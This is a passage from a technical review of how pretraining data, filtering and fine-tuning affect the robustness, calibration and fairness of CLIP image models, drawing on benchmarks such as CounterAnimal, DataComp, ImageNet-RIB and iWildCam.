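Polar bears usually appear on snow, so a model may learn to use the snow as a clue. To measure how much CLIP relies on such clues, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal:

1. Take animal names from ImageNet and download the latest 300–800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
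2. Remove photographs by hand if they are damaged or ambiguous, show the wrong animal, or show too little of it.
3. Label each photograph's background, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.
4. Run a CLIP model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) on the photographs, and keep an animal if accuracy differs by more than five points between backgrounds.
5. Put the background with the highest accuracy in an easy group and the one with the lowest in a hard group.

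This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model used to select them recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. The next table gives the results for two larger encoders.

| Pretraining data | Easy, ViT-B/16 | Hard, ViT-B/16 | Easy, ViT-L/14 | Hard, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
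| LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 80.9% | 63.3% |
| LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 90.8% | 80.6% |

More data from the same source helped little. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduced the drop between the easy and hard groups by less than two points with either encoder. Better filtering helped much more. With ViT-L/14, the drop was 16.0 points for LAION-2B and 9.4 for the smaller DataComp-1B. Among models trained on LAION-2B, larger encoders also reduced the drop, from 20.0 points with ViT-B/16 to 10.6 with ViT-bigG/14, the largest.

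However, a drop measured in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. On the logit scale, the ViT-L/14 models trained on LAION-2B and DFN-2B have the same drop, 0.86. We can also fit a line to the five LAION-2B models in the published results, leaving out ViT-B/32 because it was used in selecting the photographs. This line predicts the hard-group accuracy of the five models trained on DataComp-1B or DFN data to within 1.5 points, with errors in both directions. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness. But when accuracy on the easy group is the reference, better filtering mostly moves models further along the same line, as it did on the ImageNet variants.

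Ordinary ImageNet classifiers did better than CLIP on this test. A ViT-B/16 classifier and the DFN-2B CLIP model with the same encoder both scored 85.0% on the easy group, but on the hard group the classifier scored 75.0% and the CLIP model 70.6%. The test was biased against CLIP, because a CLIP model's mistakes determined which photographs counted as hard, so the result does not show that ImageNet classifiers are more robust in general. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because it is a collection of an ImageNet classifier's mistakes. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on a different set of misleading images, some taken from a list of known dataset artefacts. It found that CLIP resisted spurious features better than linear classifiers did, but handled ambiguous class names and text inside pictures much worse.

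The background may not be the only reason for the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal after separating each animal from its background. The gaps stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and 6 points for a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to changes in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar animals. For example, a vulture in a tree is probably sitting with its wings folded, while one against the sky is flying. CounterAnimal is therefore weaker evidence that models rely on backgrounds than that some natural photographs are harder for them.

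Wang and colleagues also explain theoretically why captions may not prevent such reliance. In their two-class model, each image has an object feature and a background feature, and the background nearly always matches the class during training. Suppose the object feature has an average strength of 1 and a variance of σ². If the background feature's strength is at least (σ² + 2)/2, a linear model trained with a simplified contrastive loss misclassifies at least about half of the images whose background matches the other class.

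They then fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each class usually had a particular background colour. These models were no more robust than an ordinary classifier fine-tuned on the same pictures, even when the captions named the colour. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes from its data rather than language.

### Confidence, unfamiliar objects and 3D changes

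Tu and colleagues compared pairs of models that share an encoder but differ in training data. Besides accuracy, they measured two properties that matter when inputs are unfamiliar.

The first is out-of-distribution detection, the ability to notice that an image shows none of the classes on offer. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that the model is more confident about a random image from a known class than about a random image from an unknown one, so 0.5 is chance. The second is calibration, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, researchers group predictions by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

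ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, and n is the total. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 78 right has an ECE of 0.12.

In the table, accuracy is the average over ImageNet and six shifted sets. "Shape" is accuracy on ImageNet pictures of objects with unusual shapes, and "3D" is accuracy under strong distortions that depend on the scene's depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. Each cell gives the first dataset's result, then the second's.

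| Datasets compared | Encoder | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Shape | 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M, MetaCLIP-400M | ViT-B/16 | 61%, 67% | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.13, 0.09 | 56%, 61% | 32%, 35% |
| LAION-2B, DFN-2B | ViT-B/16 | 64%, 70% | 0.85, 0.88 | 0.13, 0.12 | 60%, 66% | 34%, 40% |
| CommonPool (large), top 30% by CLIP score | ViT-B/16 | 43%, 53% | 0.73, 0.77 | 0.06, 0.11 | 46%, 53% | 19%, 26% |
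| LAION-400M, MetaCLIP-400M | ViT-L/14 | 68%, 76% | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.17, 0.09 | 64%, 67% | 38%, 45% |
| LAION-2B, DFN-2B | ViT-L/14 | 72%, 78% | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.11, 0.07 | 66%, 74% | 42%, 50% |
| CommonPool (extra large), top 30% by CLIP score | ViT-L/14 | 72%, 75% | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.03, 0.08 | 65%, 67% | 43%, 46% |

Tu and colleagues label the LAION datasets as unfiltered, although LAION's makers removed image-text pairs with low CLIP scores. Only the CommonPool rows therefore compare filtered with unfiltered data, while the other rows compare different ways of selecting pairs.

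The second dataset gave better results on accuracy, out-of-distribution detection, unusual shapes and 3D distortions in every row. Accuracy on unusual colours rose in five of the six comparisons, but fell from 58% to 56% in the large CommonPool comparison. A larger encoder has much the same effect as better data. The ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B and the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B have the same scores for out-of-distribution detection and unusual shapes, and are within two points of each other on accuracy and 3D distortions. The improvements on these extra tests are therefore about what we would expect from a generally better model.

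Calibration was different. CLIP-score filtering raised the calibration error by 0.05 in both CommonPool comparisons, while replacing LAION with MetaCLIP or DFN data lowered it. Temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one number, removes most of these differences. Tu and colleagues chose that number using half of ImageNet's test images. After this correction, the error was between 0.03 and 0.08 for every model in the table. With ViT-B/16, it was higher for MetaCLIP and DFN than for LAION, and with ViT-L/14 it was about the same. Anyone who needs reliable confidence scores should therefore measure calibration separately.

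Filtering by criteria other than how well image and caption match may help less. LAION-Aesthetic keeps images that a model rates as attractive. Training a model with a ConvNeXt encoder on LAION-Aesthetic instead of LAION-2B raised average accuracy from 64% to 65% but lowered accuracy under 3D distortions from 35% to 33%.

The data source also matters for detecting unfamiliar images. At the same ImageNet accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's private data did this better than models trained on LAION on three of the test sets.

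### Whose pictures and captions the filter removes

A filter that improves average accuracy can still remove data about some groups more often than others. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) measured this by applying the usual 30% CLIP-score filter to the smallest version of CommonPool and comparing the share of pairs that passed for different groups of people, languages and websites.

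CommonPool has no information about the people in its images, so Hong and colleagues inferred it. They searched captions for words about identity and found that captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than those with other identity words. For images, they used Amazon's face-recognition service, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 pictures. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards, because they passed 3.8 percentage points more often. Images of girls and young women passed more often than those of boys and young men, but the reverse was true above the age of 20.

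A second method compared each face's CLIP vector with those of people who had stated their own gender and race. It gave a smaller gap, with 28% of male images and 25% of female images passing.

Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, meaning that the filter removes more data from groups that are already rare. The term fits their results for gender but not for race. Images matched to white faces made up two-thirds of the total but passed the filter less often than images matched to Latino or Black faces. Images matched to Asian faces passed least often.

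Language had a larger effect. About 36% of captions were in English, and 48% of these passed. Since 30% of all pairs passed, only about 20% of the non-English ones did, and English captions made up about 57% of the pairs that remained. Websites in Western countries also passed more often than others, but this gap was smaller, and sometimes disappeared, when the comparison used only English text. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website type, 20 percentage points above the next, which fits Shutterstock's high average CLIP score.

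The inferred labels can be wrong, and more often for some groups than for others. The audit also doesn't show why the pass rates differ. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful descriptions, in which case any filter that selects images with matching captions would favour them. Hong and colleagues did not train models on the filtered data, so they did not test whether these differences affect accuracy.

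### Accuracy by household income, region and race

Two of DataComp's 38 tests measure how accuracy varies around the world. Dollar Street has photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes, and GeoDE has photographs of everyday objects, with equal numbers from six world regions. Gadre and colleagues compared each model's average accuracy with its accuracy on the worst group. On Dollar Street, the worst group was the poorer households, and the gap between the two accuracies was larger for models with higher average accuracy. On GeoDE, the gap did not grow, and accuracy rose in every region as the models and datasets became larger.

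The gap can grow even when results improve for poorer households. A model that recognises almost nothing has almost no gap, so some growth is likely as accuracy rises from a low level. Gadre and colleagues' models also had a smaller gap on Dollar Street than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But better models seem to help richer households more. *STAMP* (2026) reports the same pattern among image models with various architectures, where accuracy rose for all income groups but by more percentage points for richer ones. Across those models, ImageNet accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with average accuracy on Dollar Street. A model with a high ImageNet score is therefore likely to have high average accuracy on Dollar Street, but it can still have a wide gap between income groups.

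The two tests may disagree because they measure different things. GeoDE compares regions, and each region includes both rich and poor households. A model could do equally well in every region and still do worse in poor homes everywhere.

Differences between groups of people can also be large when ordinary robustness scores are close. Gadre and colleagues tested two of their largest models on FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by race, gender and age. One was trained on DataComp-1B and the other on CLIP-filtered CommonPool with six copies of the four curated sources. The two models score within a point of each other on the shifted sets. For each face, a model could choose either a label for race and gender or a crime-related term such as "thief". The table gives the share of faces for which it chose a crime-related term.

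| Race label in FairFace | DataComp-1B | CommonPool and four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 8.6% | 30.9% |

The model with the added sources made this mistake much more often for five of the seven groups and less often for the other two. The sources may not be the only cause, because the two models also used different filters, and DataComp's software blurs faces in CommonPool but not in the added sources. Gadre and colleagues stress that race and gender are not fixed categories and that nobody should use these models to make decisions about people. Their results still show that models with similar accuracy on the ImageNet variants can behave differently on faces.

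### Captions in other languages

Since CLIP-score filters favour English, one remedy is to translate captions into English before filtering. As described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that this improved accuracy on ImageNet and its variants. They also measured accuracy on GeoDE images from Africa, the region where accuracy was lowest.

| Training data, medium pool | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | ImageNet, 10 times the training | GeoDE, worst region, 10 times the training |
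|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only captions originally in English | 28.3% | 66.6% | – | – |
| Filtered by original caption | 31.6% | 68.8% | 41.4% | 74.2% |
| Filtered by translated caption | 32.9% | 70.9% | 42.7% | 77.1% |
| Both selections | 33.6% | 72.5% | 45.6% | 77.6% |

Using only English captions gave the lowest accuracy on both tests, even though ImageNet's class names are in English and many of its images come from the United States and Britain.

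Translation raised worst-region accuracy on GeoDE by more than the gain on ImageNet would predict. The prediction uses a line through the two models filtered by original caption, which differ mainly in length of training. The line has a slope of 0.63 on the logit scale. Starting from these models, the ImageNet gains from translation predict worst-region accuracies of 69.6% and 74.8%, and the measured values are 1.3 and 2.3 points higher. This estimate is rough because the line is based on only two models and the gains come from single runs. Still, most other filters raised accuracy on shifted images by no more than ImageNet accuracy predicted. Translation changed which parts of the web the selected pictures came from, and so acted more like a change of source.

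Images with English captions differ from images with captions in other languages. Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether a picture's caption had originally been in English. The classifiers were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though some pictures appear on the web with captions in several languages. Some differences are in objects that English captions seldom mention, such as the kiji, Japan's national bird, and others are in ordinary things that look different in different countries, such as stoves.

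When Nguyen and colleagues kept the top 30% of pairs by either type of caption, translation raised accuracy in all six GeoDE regions. The gain averaged 4.2 points and was largest in Africa, at 5.5. African languages made up only a small part of the training data, and translation added more captions from European languages than from African ones, so captions in African languages cannot explain all of Africa's gain. Some of it may come from pictures of Africa with captions in European languages, or from a greater variety of household objects overall, but the experiment did not separate these explanations.

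## Whether the pretraining source still matters after fine-tuning

People who need a classifier for one task, such as naming bird species, usually fine-tune a CLIP model by training it further on labelled examples of that task. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on images like those examples, but it can erase much of the robustness the model gained in pretraining. It also narrows the differences between pretraining sources. With plenty of labelled data, the choice of source makes almost no difference on some tasks, although one source's advantage on sketches can remain even after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet.

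### Why fine-tuning can erase robustness

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* fine-tuned the image encoder of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's labelled photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 77.7% to 66.0%. Accuracy on sketches rose slightly, from 48.2% to 50.9%, but this was about 18 points below the roughly 69% that the model's original accuracy line, with a slope of 0.90, would predict after such a large gain on ImageNet.

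*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* tracked pretrained models during fine-tuning and found that their effective robustness is high partway through, then fades as training continues.

One cause is the new classification layer that fine-tuning usually adds. It starts with random values, so its early errors cause large changes to an encoder that was already good. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images similar to the fine-tuning data, but it could be less accurate under a large distribution shift when the pretrained encoder was good. A common fix is to train the last layer first, then the whole model.

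Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, give a more general account using a linear image encoder. Let W₀ be its pretrained weights and let P project onto the directions in which the fine-tuning images vary. W* is the solution that the fine-tuning data alone would produce. Training until the weights stop changing gives

W = W₀(I − P) + W*

Nothing from pretraining remains in the directions that the fine-tuning images cover, and everything remains in the others. Suppose that the images vary only in the first of two coordinates, with W₀ = (1, 0.8) and W* = (2, 0). The fine-tuned weights are then (2, 0.8). A method called self-distillation adds a penalty of strength λ for changing the model's outputs on the fine-tuning images, which gives

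W = W₀(I − P/(1 + λ)) + W*/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the weights are (1.5, 0.8), halfway between the old and new values in the first coordinate.

According to the first formula, if two models with different pretraining data are fine-tuned to convergence on the same labelled images, they can differ only in directions that this training does not change. A large, varied set of images leaves fewer such directions than a small, uniform one. Real encoders are not linear and people usually stop training before convergence, so more of the effect of pretraining should remain in practice.

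### Large losses for models pretrained on LAION

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, measured how much robustness models with different pretraining data lose when fine-tuned. (The paper also appeared as *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*.) The benchmark is a collection of datasets related to ImageNet, such as sketches, renditions and ObjectNet's photographs of household objects. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one dataset and tested it on all the others, repeating this for each dataset.

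If A₀(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset j, and Aᵢ(j) is its accuracy there after fine-tuning on dataset i, the robustness improvement for i is

RIᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} [Aᵢ(j) − A₀(j)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of datasets. The mean robustness improvement, mRI, is the average of RIᵢ over all the fine-tuning datasets. A score of −10 means that fine-tuning on one dataset cost an average of 10 percentage points on the rest. Unlike effective robustness, mRI measures a change in raw accuracy and needs no accuracy line.

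| Pretraining data | Encoder | mRI, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/32 | −33.0 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | −23.8 |
| LAION-100M | ViT-B/32 | −7.3 |
| YFCC-15M | ResNet-50 | −2.6 |

The first three rows share an encoder and a source and differ mainly in the size of the pretraining set. The larger sets led to larger losses. The YFCC row differs in encoder, source and size, so we can infer little from it about Flickr as a source.

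Part of the pattern is that better models have more accuracy to lose. Fang and colleagues' YFCC model averaged only about 20% on the shifted sets, and a model that starts near that level cannot fall by 33 points. Higher starting accuracy explains a larger drop but not a lower final accuracy, so the size of the drop and the final accuracy need separate checks.

Average accuracy after fine-tuning equals average accuracy before it plus mRI, because every dataset serves as a test equally often. The LAION-2B model lost 25.7 points more than the LAION-100M model, so it would have had to start at least that far ahead to finish level. According to Hwang and colleagues, models pretrained on the largest and most varied data ended up the least robust under ordinary fine-tuning. The ranking by final accuracy was therefore close to the reverse of the ranking before fine-tuning, so a higher starting point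 cannot fully explain the larger losses.

The training settings seem to explain much of the rest. When Hwang and colleagues used AdamW, a common training algorithm, with a low learning rate (step size) of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 2.6 points, falling from 53.5% to 50.9%, and finished with the highest accuracy of all. The larger dataset had produced the better starting model, but the harsher settings erased its advantage. Comparing pretraining sources under a single fine-tuning recipe may therefore measure how well each model tolerates that recipe.

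Methods from continual learning, which aims to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones, also reduced the loss. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting penalises changes to the model's outputs on the new images, much like self-distillation in the linear theory. WiSE-FT's weight averaging also limits how far the model moves from the original, but it is applied after training has finished.

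### What survives training on ImageNet

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* provides a closer comparison of two sources, since it applied the same fine-tuning method to models pretrained on OpenAI's data and models pretrained on LAION-2B. It used smaller learning rates for the encoder's earlier layers and tuned the settings for each model size.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
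|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 81.9% | 70.7% | 55.9% | 45.0% | 22.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 82.6% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 49.1% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 85.3% | 75.6% | 66.0% | 50.9% | 47.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 85.5% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 55.4% | 41.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 87.9% | 79.6% | 82.3% | 62.6% | 71.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 87.3% | 78.4% | 81.7% | 64.8% | 59.9% |

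The two fine-tuned ViT-B/16 models are 0.2 points apart on ImageNet and 4.5 points apart on sketches. Before fine-tuning, a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M led OpenAI's by 4.2 points on sketches, so LAION's advantage seems to have persisted through further training on more than a million labelled photographs. This fits the linear theory if recognising sketches depends partly on directions in which photographs vary little. The LAION-2B models processed more samples in pretraining, which may account for some of the lead, but their ImageNet accuracy is too close to that of OpenAI's models for the lead to come from being better overall.

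The gaps narrowed in runs where the models trained on 12 million labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet before the usual fine-tuning. For ViT-L/14, LAION's lead on sketches shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7, and OpenAI's lead on ImageNet-A shrank from 11.9 to 5.3. Both models became slightly more accurate on ImageNet but lost between three and four points on ImageNet-R.

Fine-tuning also narrowed the models' differences in ordinary accuracy on other tasks. Before fine-tuning, the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M was much better than OpenAI's at recognising car models (83.6% against 64.6%) but worse at reading house numbers (34.1% against 52.0%). In the same paper, fine-tuning each model on eight tasks together reduced the gap to 6.1 points on cars and 0.1 on house numbers.

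### Few labelled examples or many

How quickly the differences between web sources disappear depends on the number of labelled examples. In *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on samples from sources including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and Shutterstock. They then fine-tuned each model on nine tasks, using 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples per class or the full training set.

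When models were fine-tuned on few examples, accuracy differed noticeably between pretraining sources. Shutterstock and LAION did best on most tasks, and Wikipedia usually did worst. RedCaps, whose captions often mention cats and dogs, did well on cat and dog breeds. Shutterstock led on textures, and "pattern" and "texture" are among the most common words in its captions. Most of these differences shrank when models were fine-tuned on the full training sets.

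| Task, full training set | No pretraining | Worst source | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 44.6% | 61.1% | 68.6% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 68.0% | 83.2% | 87.8% |
| Clip art | 55.2% | 69.0% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.8% | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 89.1% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Average of nine tasks | 65.7% | 79.5% | 82.4% |

Pretraining on even the worst source raised the average by 13.8 points, and choosing the best source for each task added only 2.9 more. The source still made a 7.5-point difference on textures, where the full training set is small, but no difference on camera-trap photographs, where that set has about 14,000 images for 15 classes.

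Entezari and colleagues chose each model's fine-tuning settings by its accuracy on the test set, which somewhat inflates all the results and may hide small differences. Their test data also resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, the camera-trap pictures in both sets came from the same locations. The vanishing gap is therefore in ordinary accuracy, not robustness.

### Animals photographed by new cameras

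Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tested robustness on a similar task using iWildCam, which has about 130,000 training photographs of 182 animal species, taken by automatic cameras. The reference test uses photographs from the same cameras on other days, and the shifted test uses photographs from cameras in new places. They scored models by macro F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications and gives rare species the same weight as common ones.

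On this task, models pretrained on ImageNet lie on a clearly higher line than models trained only on iWildCam. To find out why, Ramanujan and colleagues changed one property of the pretraining data at a time. For each version of the data, they pretrained several standard image classifiers, fine-tuned them on iWildCam for up to 12 epochs, and fitted a new line.

| Property of the pretraining data | Versions compared | Effect on the line after fine-tuning |
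|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 5,000 to 150,000, and all of ImageNet | More images gave a higher line |
| Detail of the labels | 1,000 ImageNet classes, merged into as few as 5 | Coarser labels lowered it, but by less |
| Kind of class | Only animals or only objects | Almost none |
| Variety within each class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses, same total | None |
| More classes or more images per class | Up to four times as many of either, same total | None |
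| Source of photographs | ImageNet or iNaturalist | Almost none |
| Artificial images | Fractals, or pictures from an image generator | Fractals gave a much lower line; generated pictures matched photographs at 150,000 images |

The amount of pretraining data affected robustness most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave no more robustness than skipping pretraining, but 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, helped noticeably. Even pretraining on fractals gave more robustness than no pretraining. Pretraining on 1.2 million generated images gave slightly less robustness than pretraining on as many photographs, perhaps because the generator tends to put a single object in the middle.

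This need not contradict the earlier finding that more data of the same kind moves a model along its line without raising it, because the models in those experiments trained only on that data. Here the fine-tuning data stays fixed, and pretraining determines what the model has learned before fine-tuning begins. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained CLIP on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION pairs without fine-tuning, and the number of pairs hardly changed the lines on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

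The most relevant result for web sources comes from a smaller, preliminary experiment that fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on YFCC-15M, 15 million LAION pairs and OpenAI's 400 million pairs. All of them fell on the same line as the classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Changing the source moved models along this line but not off it, although YFCC and LAION have clearly different lines on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch before fine-tuning. The benefit of more data also seems to level off, since hundreds of millions of pairs gave no higher line than ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs.

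The pattern seen with new cameras does not hold for every kind of shift. Pretraining did not change the line on a set of satellite images or on most pairs of styles in DomainNet. The clearest exception was fine-tuning on infographics and testing on sketches, where pretraining on ImageNet helped, but only with detailed labels. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 removed the benefit there, but reduced it only slightly on iWildCam.

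### Choosing a source for a model that will be fine-tuned

The two main studies measured different kinds of robustness, and their results appear to disagree. More pretraining data led to larger losses in one and greater robustness in the other. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on one style of image and tested on others, which measures how much general ability the model keeps. Ramanujan and colleagues tested the fine-tuned task itself under new conditions and compared the result with that of a model without pretraining. A model can lose the ability to recognise sketches and still identify deer in images from an unfamiliar camera. The ranges of pretraining dataset size also hardly overlap, since the controlled changes on iWildCam stopped at about a million images and the LAION models in the other study started at 100 million.

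When the labelled dataset is large and the model will be used on the same kinds of pictures in new places, there is therefore little reason to search for the ideal web source, and a large collection of natural photographs should do. The source deserves more attention when labels are scarce or the model must handle styles that the labelled data lacks. If the labelled data has only photographs but users will also submit drawings, a source rich in drawings is the safer choice, as LAION's lead on sketches after fine-tuning suggests. That lead will last only if the fine-tuning is gentle enough, which is a reason to measure accuracy on the shifted images before and after.

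Recent work has focused more on the fine-tuning method than on the pretraining source. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) keeps the pretraining data fixed and varies the task, from general objects to birds and dog breeds, mainly to study adversarial attacks. *TRACER* adds a penalty that keeps the model close to a weighted average of its own earlier versions, including the pretrained one. With an ordinary running average, which follows the model closely, the penalty fades as training settles, but the new weighting keeps it active for longer. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report that TRACER improves accuracy on shifted images for three CLIP encoders. Their linear theory explains this gain only in part, because it also predicts that, with enough training, the method reaches the same solution as ordinary fine-tuning in the directions that the new data covers. The benefit must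 then come from stopping earlier or from behaviour that a linear model lacks.

None of these studies fine-tuned models from all six web sources on the same labelled photographs and compared their robustness on sketches and on the household objects in ObjectNet. Doing so would show whether Shutterstock keeps its advantage on sketches and RedCaps its advantage on ObjectNet. The settings would have to be tuned separately for each model, since a single learning rate was enough to turn LAION-2B from the best starting point into the worst.
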